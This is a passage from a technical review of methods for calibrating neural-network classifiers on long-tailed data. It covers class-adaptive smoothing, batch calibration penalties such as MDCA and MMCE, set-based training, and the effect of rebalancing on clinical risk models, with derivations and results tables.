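*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* treats the same property as an advantage. Mixup leaves the training prior unchanged, so it can reduce over-confidence while logit adjustment handles the prior. Logit adjustment would go wrong if the data augmentation changed that prior, so it is not guaranteed to work with UniMix, which changes the class shares.

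### Class-distribution-aware smoothing

Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, use a simpler rule in ordinary one-stage training. The smoothing strength of class $k$ is

$$\epsilon_k = 0.1 + 0.01\,\frac{N_k}{N_{\max}}$$

The penalty strengths differ very little between classes. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, they range from 0.1001 for the rarest class to 0.11 for the most common, with ideal logit gaps of 6.8 and 6.7. Under label-aware smoothing, the ideal gaps for the same two classes differ by 1.8.

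| Training on CIFAR-100-LT | Accuracy, factor 10 | ECE, factor 10 | Accuracy, factor 100 | ECE, factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.6% | 18.0% | 38.6% | 32.8% |
| Uniform smoothing, 0.1 | 58.0% | 9.2% | 37.9% | 4.5% |
| Class-distribution-aware smoothing | 58.4% | 7.8% | 37.9% | 3.8% |

Uniform smoothing achieved 28.3 of the 29.0 points of reduction in ECE at the higher imbalance. Another metric, which compares uncertainty with error rates, was worse with class-dependent smoothing (0.047) than with uniform smoothing (0.040). The researchers did not report the spread over repeated runs, and smoothing strengths this similar could hardly have a large effect, so the remaining differences may be noise.

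### A multiplier for each class

The rules above require the researcher to decide beforehand which classes need the most smoothing. Liu, Rony and colleagues (2022), in *Class Adaptive Network Calibration*, let a validation set decide. Their method, class adaptive label smoothing (CALS), builds on the margin penalty, which acts when a class's logit falls more than a margin $m$ below the highest one. With $d_k = \max_j z_j - z_k$ for that gap, the loss for one image is

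$$L = -\log p_y + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P\!\left(\frac{d_k}{m} - 1,\; \rho_k,\; \lambda_k\right)$$

Each class has a multiplier $\lambda_k$ and a second parameter $\rho_k$, which sets how steeply the penalty grows with the gap. The penalty function is

$$P(u, \rho, \lambda) = \begin{cases} \lambda u + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho u^2 & \text{if } \lambda + \rho u \ge 0 \\ -\lambda^2/(2\rho) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

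and its slope with respect to $u$ is $\max(0, \lambda + \rho u)$. The technique comes from constrained optimisation, where it is called the augmented Lagrangian method. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Set every $\lambda_k$ to 0.000001 and every $\rho_k$ to 1.
2. Train the network for one epoch, which is one pass through the training data.
3. For every validation image, compute the slope $\max(0,\, \lambda_k + \rho_k(d_k/m - 1))$ for each class. The average over all the images becomes the new $\lambda_k$.
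4. Every ten epochs, check whether the class's average gap still exceeds the margin and has not shrunk enough. If so, multiply $\rho_k$ by 1.2.
5. Return to step 2 until training ends.

A class's multiplier therefore grows while the class's logit is too far below the highest logit on validation images, and shrinks once the gap is small. Liu, Rony and colleagues use validation images because a network soon overfits its training images. They also tested a cruder rule that multiplies or divides $\lambda_k$ by 1.1 depending on whether the class's penalty has risen or fallen.

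### What a larger multiplier does to a rarely predicted class

A class that the network rarely predicts usually has a large gap, so it tends to receive a large multiplier. The penalty pushes its logit up with a strength of

$$\frac{1}{Km}\,\max\!\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \rho_k\Bigl(\frac{d_k}{m} - 1\Bigr)\right)$$

A larger $\lambda_k$ strengthens this push and makes it start at a smaller gap, $m(1 - \lambda_k/\rho_k)$ instead of $m$. When class $k$ has the highest logit, its gap is zero however large that logit is, so $\lambda_k$ has no effect for that image. Therefore $\lambda_k$ doesn't limit confidence in predictions of class $k$, and that confidence depends on the multipliers of all the other classes.

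On an image of another class, cross-entropy pushes the logit of class $k$ down with a strength equal to its probability $p_k$. If the network could set each logit freely, the logit would settle where the two pushes are equal. With 1,000 classes, $m = 10$, $\rho_k = 1$ and a probability of 0.9 for the leading class, the balance is as follows:

| Multiplier | Gap at balance | Probability of the class |
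|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 11.2 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.00009 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.00097 |

For large multipliers, the probability of class $k$ is roughly $\lambda_k/(Km)$. Uniform label smoothing gives every class a target probability of at least $\epsilon/K$, so the multiplier $\lambda_k$ acts like a smoothing strength of $\lambda_k/m$ for class $k$. The penalty's pushes on the other logits add up to a downward push on the leading logit. If every multiplier were 1, the leading class would settle at a probability of about 0.91.

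The rarest class of ImageNet-LT makes up 0.000043 of the training images. With a multiplier of 10, its predicted probability on images of other classes would be 22 times that, which is close to its share of the balanced test set. But as with uniform smoothing, the extra probability would not depend on how well an image fits the class. The penalty also pushes harder as the gap grows, so it acts most strongly on the images that fit the class worst, whereas a prior correction favours those that already fit it fairly well.

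The multiplier matters little for the rare class's own images. If the network misclassifies one, cross-entropy pushes the rare class's logit up with a strength of nearly 1, about a thousand times the push from a multiplier of 10.

### The comparison on ImageNet-LT

Liu, Rony and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet-LT with each method and tested it on the balanced test set. They also applied temperature scaling, using the validation set to choose one temperature for each network:

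| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Class-wise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 37.9% | 28.1% | 3.7% | 0.090% |
| Focal loss | 36.0% | 18.4% | 2.5% | 0.087% |
| Label smoothing | 37.9% | 10.5% | 3.3% | 0.072% |
| Margin penalty | 38.3% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0.072% |
| CALS | 38.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.069% |

CALS has the lowest ECE by far. However, using a single temperature for all classes removes 24.4 of the cross-entropy network's 28.1 points of ECE, so most of its error was general over-confidence, which can be corrected without a separate penalty for each class. The cross-entropy network's ECE was also unusually high. With the same dataset and a 50-layer network, Zhong and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.7% for ordinary training, and *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* (2023) reports 10.2%.

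Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the multipliers did not correct for the prior. Subtracting the log prior after training raised accuracy on ImageNet-LT by 3.5 points for Menon and colleagues, and LWS raised it by 5.5 for Zhong and colleagues, whereas CALS raised it by 0.7. MiSLAS was 14 points more accurate than CALS and had a slightly lower ECE, but Liu, Rony and colleagues left it out of their comparison, which covered only one-stage methods that leave the prior in place.

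The low ECE is also weak evidence of good calibration on rare classes, because ECE pools all predictions and errors in opposite directions can cancel. The class-wise error, which counts all classes equally, improved by only 23%, compared with 92% for ECE. CALS beat the margin penalty by only 0.003 percentage points on this measure. The CALS error of 0.069 points is also large for a test set in which each class makes up 0.1% of the images, since a network that always gave a class a probability of zero would have an error of 0.1 points on that class.

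### Dependence on the validation set

Step 3 of CALS averages the gap of each class over all validation images, so the multipliers depend on how many images come from each class. Suppose the logit of a rare class is 12 below the highest on images of classes with more than 100 training images, and 6 below on all others. Classes of that size supply 39% of a balanced ImageNet-LT sample and 77% of a sample with the training shares:

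| Validation set | Average gap | Multiplier after the first epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 8.3 | 0.08 |
| Training shares | 10.6 | 0.15 |

With a margin of 10, the same network would get a multiplier about twice as large from the imbalanced set. The parameter $\rho_k$ could also grow only on that set, because its average gap exceeds the margin.

Liu, Rony and colleagues list as a limitation that the validation set must have the same distribution as the training set, and say that nearly every benchmark satisfies this. Their ImageNet-LT experiment is an exception, because its validation set has 20 images of every class. It has 2,720 images of the 136 rarest classes, whereas the training set has only 1,643. The balanced validation set probably helped CALS on the balanced test set, but someone with a real long-tailed problem would seldom have so many spare images of rare classes. In a validation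 set of 20,000 images drawn from the natural population, a class with a 0.004% share would have less than one image on average.

### Results for individual classes

Liu, Rony and colleagues plot multipliers for individual classes only on the balanced ImageNet, and only for the three classes with the highest average multipliers and the three with the lowest. They do not show whether rare classes received larger multipliers on ImageNet-LT, or how calibration changed for any of those classes.

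Murugesan, Silva-Rodriguez and colleagues, from the same group, later applied class multipliers to medical image segmentation. In *Class and Region-Adaptive Constraints for Network Calibration* (2024), they gave each organ separate multipliers for its interior and its boundary. They compared this with a single fixed penalty weight on heart and abdominal scans, using two networks for each. ECE improved in three of the four comparisons, for example from 6.8% to 5.7% on heart scans with one network, and worsened from 2.5% to 2.9% in the fourth. They pooled ECE over all the organs, so an organ with few pixels could still be badly calibrated.

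A newer paper from this line of work, *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), does report results by class. It trains networks for conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, here 90%. Each class's multiplier rises when the sets for its validation images are too large. The multiplier depends only on those images, so the class mix of the validation set no longer affects it, but the estimate is noisy for a class with few images.

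On CIFAR-10-LT, other training methods gave larger prediction sets for rarer classes, and those sets contained the true class less often. Marani and colleagues' method reduced both problems. On ImageNet-LT, it cut the average set from 9.3 classes with cross-entropy to 5.0. The average distance between each class's coverage (how often its sets contain the true class) and 90% fell from 5.3 to 4.4 points. With 50 test images per class, sampling noise alone would produce a distance of about 3.4 points. The calibration and test sets were balanced. Coverage does not measure whether the probabilities are right, because conformal prediction chooses its threshold on held-out data to compensate for scores that are too high or too low.

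The closest evidence on probabilities comes from work on image mixing. *Enhanced Long-Tailed Recognition with Contrastive CutMix Augmentation* (2024) draws reliability diagrams for only the rare classes of CIFAR-100-LT, with an imbalance factor of 100. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly, left the network over-confident on these classes. A version that favours rare classes reduced the over-confidence but lowered accuracy. If the diagrams group images by true class, as the usual split into common, middle and rare classes does, even a calibrated network could look over-confident. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) reports better accuracy and ECE for its own mixing method than for several forms of mixup at imbalance factors of 10 and 100, but it measures ECE over all classes together.

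## Can a network be trained on the calibration gap itself?

The penalties described so far act on things that accompany miscalibration, such as high confidence or large logit gaps. A more direct approach is to add the difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies to the loss during training. The usual calibration errors do not work because they group predictions into bins, and gradient descent cannot follow the jump when a prediction moves from one bin to the next. A calibration penalty also cannot replace the main loss, because a perfectly calibrated classifier can still be useless for telling classes apart. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, therefore minimise the penalty and the main loss together.

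### Matching class averages in each batch

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues proposed a penalty called MDCA (multi-class difference in confidence and accuracy). Networks train on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the training data, with one training step per batch. For each class, MDCA compares the average predicted probability in the batch with the class's share of the batch. With $M$ images in the batch, $p_{ik}$ for the probability of class $k$ on image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ equal to 1 if the image belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, the loss is

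$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{ik} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{ik}\right|$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a batch of 128 contains three cats and the cat probabilities add up to 5, the gap for cats is 2/128, or 0.016. The main loss can be cross-entropy, label smoothing or focal loss.

The penalty covers every class, including those the network does not predict, and Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that this helps rare classes. But it measures only one average per class, so errors in opposite directions cancel. For the rare class in the earlier reliability table, MDCA would measure only the signed gap of 0.0011, not the bin-by-bin error of 0.0047.

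MDCA's effect on a logit also depends on the probability. Let $s_k$ be $+1$ if the average for class $k$ is too high in the batch and $-1$ if it is too low. The slope of the penalty with respect to the logit of class $k$ on image $i$ is then

$$\frac{\beta}{KM}\,p_{ik}\Bigl(s_k - \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j\,p_{ij}\Bigr)$$

MDCA's push on the logit weakens as $p_{ik}$ approaches zero, as the entropy penalty's does. On images of other classes, cross-entropy pushes the same logit with a strength of $p_{ik}/M$. With ten classes and $\beta = 1$, MDCA can change cross-entropy's push by at most a fifth.

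Cross-entropy already makes a fully fitted network's average predicted probability for each class match that class's share of the whole training set, so MDCA can add something only through differences between batches. If the network has memorised its training images, the averages match the class shares in every batch and the penalty is close to zero.

On balanced datasets, MDCA worked best with focal loss. A 56-layer network on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 9.3% with cross-entropy, 9.0% with cross-entropy and MDCA, 2.3% with focal loss, and 0.7% with focal loss and MDCA. Focal loss therefore accounts for most of the reduction. Adding MDCA to cross-entropy helped more with a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, where it lowered ECE from 4.3% to 1.7%.

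### The results on imbalanced CIFAR-10

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 after thinning its classes by the procedure of Cui and colleagues. These are the class-wise calibration errors in percentage points:

| Training | Factor 10 | Factor 50 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.84 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Focal loss | 1.47 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
| Label smoothing | 1.49 | 2.63 | 2.08 |
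| MMCE (a penalty on confidence) | 1.51 | 2.91 | 2.16 |
| Focal loss and MDCA | 1.18 | 2.30 | 2.69 |

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' method was the best calibrated at imbalance factors of 10 and 50, but at 100 both label smoothing and MMCE had clearly lower errors, contrary to the paper's claim that the method was best at every factor. The gain from adding MDCA to focal loss was 19% at a factor of 10, 23% at 50 and only 7% at 100. The researchers reported neither accuracies nor the spread over repeated runs for this experiment.

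Cui and colleagues' procedure leaves the test set balanced, so these errors include the effect of prior shift. MDCA cannot remove that effect, because its targets are class shares in batches of imbalanced training data. Label smoothing pulls every class towards an equal share. This suits a balanced test set and may partly explain why label smoothing has low error at the highest imbalance.

The errors for individual classes come from datasets without rare classes. One is SVHN, a collection of house-number digits with an imbalance factor of 2.7, in which every class has thousands of training images. There, focal loss with MDCA had the lowest error on seven of ten classes. The other is the balanced CIFAR-10, where the largest improvements over focal loss alone were on classes that networks often confuse:

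| Class | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Focal loss and MDCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.97 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Dog | 1.47 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Bird | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Car | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Truck | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

MDCA made calibration worse for cars and trucks. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, who call trucks a minority class, also show a truck image that the network trained with MDCA classifies more confidently than the one trained with cross-entropy. A single image is little evidence about calibration, however.

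### When a rare class is missing from the batch

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues used batches of 128 images and do not discuss classes that are missing from a batch. The following argument is derived from their formula, but they neither report it nor test it.

A class that makes up 0.5% of the training data is absent from a random batch of 128 with probability $0.995^{128} \approx 0.53$. Its target in such a batch is zero, so the penalty lowers the class's probability on every image. If the batch contains one image of the class, the target is 1/128, or 0.78%, which is above 0.5%, so the penalty raises the probability on every image. Both pushes have the same strength because the slope of an absolute value does not depend on the size of the gap. The downward push is slightly more frequent, so the penalty lowers the class's probability on average.

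Suppose the network cannot tell members of the class from other cases and gives every case the same probability $a$. With $t$ for the class's share of a random batch, the average slope of the gap with respect to $a$ is

$$d = P(t < a) - P(t > a)$$

The expected gap is smallest where $a$ is the median of the batch shares, which here is zero. Cross-entropy pulls towards the true share $\pi$. With many classes, the two pulls balance at about

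$$a = \frac{\pi}{1 + \beta d/K}$$

With two classes, the gaps of both classes are always equal, and $\beta d$ takes the place of $\beta d/K$. With $\beta = 1$ and batches of 128, the penalty lowers the rare class's probability by the following amounts:

| Share of the class | Batches without it | Reduction with 2 classes | Reduction with 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 53% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.2% | 77% | 35% | 5% |
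| 0.1% | 88% | 43% | 7% |

The penalty can therefore cause the under-confidence it is meant to cure, but the effect is large only in some settings. A two-class fraud detector could lose nearly half of its probability for a rare type of fraud. With ten classes, the effect is small unless $\beta$ is large, and $\beta = 10$ gives about the same reductions as in the two-class column. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tried values up to 50 but generally found the best calibration near 1. In CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the rarest class makes up 0.4% of the examples, and at $\beta = 1$ it would lose only 2% of its probability. The missing-class effect is therefore probably too small to explain MDCA's weak result there.

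The argument also holds if the network recognises some members. If it gives half of the class a probability near 1, those images add the same amount to both sides of the gap, and the penalty acts on the remaining half, which is missing from batches even more often.

Squaring the gap instead of taking its absolute value would remove the distortion, because an expected squared difference is smallest at the mean of the batch shares, which is $\pi$.

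Larger batches eventually help, but not steadily. In a batch of 256, the class with a 0.5% share has a median of one member, or 0.39% of the batch, and in the two-class case the penalty would lower its probability by 21%, more than in a batch of 128. In a batch of 1,024, the median is five members, or 0.49%, and the reduction is about 2%. The median stays at zero until the batch exceeds about 1,500 images for the rarest class of CIFAR-100-LT, and about 16,000 for the rarest class of ImageNet-LT. On balanced CIFAR-10, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found the best calibration with batches of 64 or 128 and slightly worse results with larger ones, which they attribute to poorer generalisation.

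A network trained on larger random batches still learns the training prior, so its probabilities suit a population with the same class shares. Class-balanced batches, drawn by choosing a class at random and then one of its images, lead it to learn a uniform prior instead. With 100 classes, each class is still missing from 28% of balanced batches of 128. This pulls the probabilities of all classes down equally, and the effect cancels when the softmax makes them add up to 1. The network's probabilities then suit a balanced population and need a prior correction for any other.

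Combining the two priors would make the parts of the loss conflict. If a network is trained with Balanced Softmax on ordinary batches and MDCA is computed from the unadjusted logits, the main loss fits those logits to a balanced population. Their average probabilities for rare classes are then far above the training shares, and the MDCA penalty pushes them back down. Computing MDCA from the adjusted logits, which include the training prior, would avoid the conflict.

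### Penalties on confidence alone

Kumar and colleagues' penalty, the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), avoids bins by comparing predictions in pairs. With $q_i$ for the confidence of prediction $i$ and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(c_i - q_i)(c_j - q_j)\,e^{-|q_i - q_j|/0.4}$$

The last factor, the kernel, is 1 when two predictions have equal confidence and falls as their confidences move apart. If predictions with similar confidence are wrong more often than their confidence implies, their products are mostly positive and the penalty grows. Kumar and colleagues prove that, over the whole population, the measure is zero only when confidence is perfectly calibrated. In training they give right and wrong predictions equal total weight, because networks make few errors on training data.

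Training with MMCE lowered ECE from 4.3% to 1.2% for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, and from 19.6% to 6.9% for a 32-layer one on CIFAR-100. It also kept more high-confidence predictions than the alternatives. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network trained with MMCE had confidence above 99% on 72% of test images, and 99.7% of those predictions were right. The share of images above 99% was only 40% after temperature scaling of an ordinary network, and only 7% with the entropy penalty. However, when a network classifies every training example correctly, MMCE pushes confidence towards 1, as cross-entropy does, and cannot prevent overfitting.

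Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), keep the bins but soften their edges. A prediction with confidence $q$ belongs to bin $b$, centred at $\xi_b$, with weight

$$u_b(q) = \frac{\exp\bigl(-(q-\xi_b)^2/T\bigr)}{\sum_{b'}\exp\bigl(-(q-\xi_{b'})^2/T\bigr)}$$

When $T$ is small, the soft bins are nearly the same as ordinary ones. Because the weights change smoothly, the soft-binned ECE has a gradient that training can use. On CIFAR-100, focal loss alone left the network under-confident, with an ECE of 4.7%, and adding the soft-binned penalty reduced this to 2.3%. A related penalty, which rewards certainty in right predictions and uncertainty in wrong ones, reduced it to 1.6%. Unlike label smoothing or the entropy penalty, these penalties can correct under-confidence as well as over-confidence.

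Wang and Golebiowski (2024), in *Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization*, use a calibration measure to choose the strength of another regulariser. A small additional network reads the feature vector of each training example and outputs a focal-loss exponent $\gamma$ for it. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The main network trains on a batch with focal loss, using the chosen exponents.
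2. The updated main network classifies a batch of held-out images, and the additional network changes its weights to reduce the calibration error on them.

The calibration error in the second step compares each prediction's confidence with the accuracy of predictions of similar confidence, giving more weight to those closest in confidence. Only the main network is used at test time. On CIFAR-100, the method lowered ECE from 8.4% with cross-entropy to 1.9%, a reduction of 77%, but class-wise calibration error fell by only 18%. On Tiny-ImageNet, ECE fell from 8.1% to 5.8% and class-wise calibration error did not improve. The share of misclassified images rose by about one percentage point or less on each dataset. In the same experiments, MMCE did no better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, in contrast to Kumar and colleagues' results.

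All three methods give rare-class predictions little weight. Suppose a class makes up 0.5% of the data and the network predicts it for one image in 400. Only 27% of batches of 128 then contain such a prediction, and a single prediction makes up less than 1% of the batch, so even a large error in its confidence hardly changes a soft-binned ECE. In MMCE, errors of opposite sign can also offset each other. An under-confident rare-class prediction at 0.60 and an over-confident common-class prediction at 0.95 still get a kernel weight of 0.42 as a pair, so the negative product of their errors lowers the penalty. A class that the network never predicts has no direct influence on any of these measures.

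Karandikar and colleagues acknowledge that improving overall calibration may not improve it for every group, and suggest applying their penalties to each protected group separately. The penalties could also be applied to each class separately, but most batches would contain no predictions of the rarest classes. Holding out data does not solve this either. Wang and Golebiowski set aside a tenth of the training images for adjusting the additional network, which would leave an average of half an image for a class with five. They tested only on balanced datasets. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) generalises kernel penalties to several forms of calibration, so the kernel approach is not limited to confidence in the predicted class.

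### Training on sets of examples

Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2023), in *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models*, leave out the calibration penalty and change the task instead. Their reasoning is that calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a network should learn from sets. In odd-$k$-out learning, each training example is a set of images built as follows:

1. Choose a class at random, with equal chances for all classes, and draw two of its images.
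2. Choose $k$ other classes in the same way and draw one image from each.
3. Add up the network's logits over all $k+2$ images and apply the softmax to the sums.
4. Compute the cross-entropy with the class of the pair as the correct answer.

At test time the network classifies single images as usual. In most experiments $k$ was 1, and a second output layer learned to predict the odd class and was discarded after training.

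Adding up the logits of the images in each training set lets a network fit these sets without extreme confidence in single images. Suppose a network with ten classes always gives an image's true class a logit that is higher than the others by a fixed amount. If it is 99% sure of the pair's class in a set of three, it is only 92% sure of a single image's class. Raising a class's logit on its own images lowers the loss when they form the pair but raises it when one of them is the odd image. Muttenthaler and colleagues prove that, for a network that treats all images of a class alike, the loss has a single finite minimum in each logit if the others stay fixed. The logits can still grow together without limit, so the method slows over-confidence but does not rule it out.

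They also analyse inputs that are rare in the training data. In their example, two classes are equally common, and almost all images look the same and could belong to either. A tiny fraction of images are distinctive and come in two kinds, one always belonging to the first class and the other always to the second. Ordinary cross-entropy would give each distinctive image a probability of 1 for its true class, whereas odd-$k$-out learning gives it 2/3. This is because, in nearly every set that contains a distinctive image, the other two images are uninformative, and the distinctive one is part of the pair twice as often as it is the odd one out.

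Muttenthaler and colleagues consider this caution desirable when safety matters, because a few examples may not represent all the inputs that look like them. But if the examples are representative, the network is under-confident by 33 points. The method therefore suits a network that has memorised a few rare images and become over-confident, but it could make existing under-confidence worse. Both classes in the theorem are equally common, so it concerns rare inputs rather than rare classes.

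The argument for using sets on small or imbalanced datasets is that networks easily overfit the few images of a rare class, and sets also let them learn from relations between images. Even a small class yields many sets. Five images form ten pairs, and in CIFAR-100-LT, combining each pair with each image from the other classes in turn gives more than 100,000 sets. Because the method chooses classes with equal probability, it also removes the training prior, so its probabilities suit a balanced population.

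In the long-tailed experiments, three common classes shared 90% of the training images and the other 7 or 97 classes shared the rest. Muttenthaler and colleagues varied the size of the training set and averaged the results. They measured calibration partly by the gap between a network's average log loss and the average entropy of its outputs, which is zero for a calibrated network. Each entry gives test accuracy in per cent and then this gap:

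| Training | MNIST (handwritten digits) | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.2 / 0.72 | 68.2 / 1.08 | 30.2 / 1.85 | 2.7 / 2.64 |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 80.2 / 0.56 | 71.5 / 0.76 | 33.8 / 0.37 | 5.2 / 0.19 |
| Focal loss | 76.4 / 0.33 | 69.9 / 0.31 | 33.9 / 0.30 | 6.0 / 0.20 |
| Class-balanced batches | 81.4 / 0.71 | 71.2 / 1.28 | 44.7 / 1.44 | 13.7 / 6.36 |
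| Class-balanced batches, label smoothing | 80.8 / 0.38 | 71.1 / 0.11 | 44.7 / 0.47 | 14.0 / 1.14 |
| Odd-$k$-out, $k = 1$ | 85.7 / 0.09 | 74.0 / 0.33 | 45.0 / 0.50 | 14.1 / 1.16 |

Odd-$k$-out learning had the highest accuracy on all four datasets. It beat the next best method by 4.3 points on MNIST and 2.6 points on FashionMNIST. On the CIFAR datasets, class-balanced batches alone produced almost all of the improvement over ordinary training, and using sets added half a point or less.

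The method's calibration results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests, which ranks it among the best two or three for long-tailed training. It had the smallest entropy gap on MNIST but ranked fourth of seven methods on each of the other datasets. Its ECE was also the best on MNIST, but elsewhere it was equal to label smoothing's or slightly worse. However, some of the methods with smaller gaps hardly worked as classifiers. Class-weighted cross-entropy had the smallest gap on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of only 5%. Similarly, ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest ECE in Sarkar's comparison, although its predictions were almost uniform.

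More odd images improved calibration on the two CIFAR datasets. Raising $k$ from 1 to 3 lowered the gap from 0.50 to 0.15 on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and from 1.16 to 0.77 on long-tailed CIFAR-100. Removing the odd images raised it to 1.37 on CIFAR-10 and 3.74 on CIFAR-100. Muttenthaler and colleagues computed all these measures over common and rare classes together.

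## Do resampling and reweighting repair rare-class confidence?

Class-balanced batches, which produced most of the accuracy gains in Muttenthaler and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, are one of several older remedies that make rare classes count for more in training. Researchers mostly judge these remedies by how many rare cases the classifier finds, and by that measure they usually help. They also raise the predicted probabilities of rare classes, whether or not those probabilities were too low.

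### How rebalancing changes the learned prior

Four methods are common:

- Over-sampling repeats rare-class examples until the classes are equal in size.
- Under-sampling discards common-class examples at random.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) creates artificial rare-class examples between existing ones.
- Class weighting keeps the data as they are and multiplies the loss on each example of class $k$ by a weight $w_k$, which is larger for rare classes.

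Among many cases with the same input $x$, the average class-weighted cross-entropy is $-\sum_k w_k P(k \mid x)\log p_k$. It is smallest at

$$p_k = \frac{w_k\,P(k \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(j \mid x)}$$

With $w_k = 1/\pi_k$, the network learns the probabilities for a balanced population, as if the odds correction were part of training. Over-sampling and under-sampling lead to the same ideal output, because repeating or dropping examples changes a class's share of the total loss just as a weight does.

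To rebalance the classes in the blood-test example, a researcher could discard 800 of the 900 healthy patients, use each of the 100 sick patients nine times, or give the sick patients a weight of 9. With any of these methods, the ideal classifier gives flagged patients a disease probability of 0.90 and unflagged patients 0.18. The correct values in the original clinic are 0.50 and 0.024. The rebalanced classifier predicts about 295 sick patients instead of 100, and its Brier score of 0.106 is worse than the 0.090 from giving everyone a probability of 0.10. It is over-confident about the disease, and an ordinary classifier makes the opposite error on a balanced population. The margins that Lyu and colleagues tuned inflated rare-class probabilities in the same way as rebalancing.

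The methods differ in how they treat a finite dataset. Under-sampling loses information about the common class. Over-sampling shows a network the same few rare examples repeatedly, which makes them easier to memorise. SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of the method, give its rule as

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i)$$

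where $x_i$ is a rare example, $x_j$ is one of its five nearest rare-class neighbours and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new points lie between real ones, so the class appears more compact than it is. If $x_j$ were any other member of the class, the new points would have two-thirds of the real variance. Choosing near neighbours makes the shrinkage smaller, but SMOTE still changes the likelihood $P(x \mid k)$ as well as the prior. Prior correction assumes that only the prior has changed.

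### Clinical risk models

Logistic regression is a useful test case for rebalancing because it is usually well calibrated without it. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, between 3 and 24 predictors, and an outcome occurring in 30%, 10% or 1% of cases. The study repeated each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new cases with the original class shares.

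Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant $a$ that best corrects a model's log-odds on the test data:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = a + \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

A negative intercept means the predicted probabilities $\hat p$ are too high. If balancing the classes changes only the prior, the intercept should equal $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, so comparing the measured intercept with this value tests that explanation.

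Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also built models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data on 3,369 women. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, supply a comparison for neural networks. They trained one to predict self-reported diabetes from a telephone survey of 253,680 US adults. The table compares the intercept expected from the prior with the intercepts the researchers measured after over-sampling, under-sampling or SMOTE:

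| Model and data | Share of rare class | Expected intercept | Measured intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, simulated | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Logistic regression, simulated | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Logistic regression, simulated | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Logistic regression, ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Neural network, diabetes | 14% | −1.82 | −1.47 to −1.83 |

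The measured intercepts are close to the expected ones, so the change of prior explains nearly all of the average error. An intercept of −4.6 means the predicted odds are about 99 times too high. Without rebalancing, the intercepts were between −0.09 and 0.06.

The ovarian models ranked tumours about equally well with and without rebalancing. Their AUCs, the probability that a random malignant tumour scores higher than a random benign one, were all between 0.79 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary logistic regression correctly identified only 31% of malignant tumours but 96% of benign ones. Lowering its threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had about the same effect as rebalancing. Either way, the models correctly identified 69% to 75% of malignant tumours and 74% to 78% of benign ones.

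Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for each unnecessary treatment. The penalty is $t/(1-t)$ at a threshold $t$, so a doctor who treats at a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. At thresholds of 0.3 or higher, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, which is worse than treating nobody.

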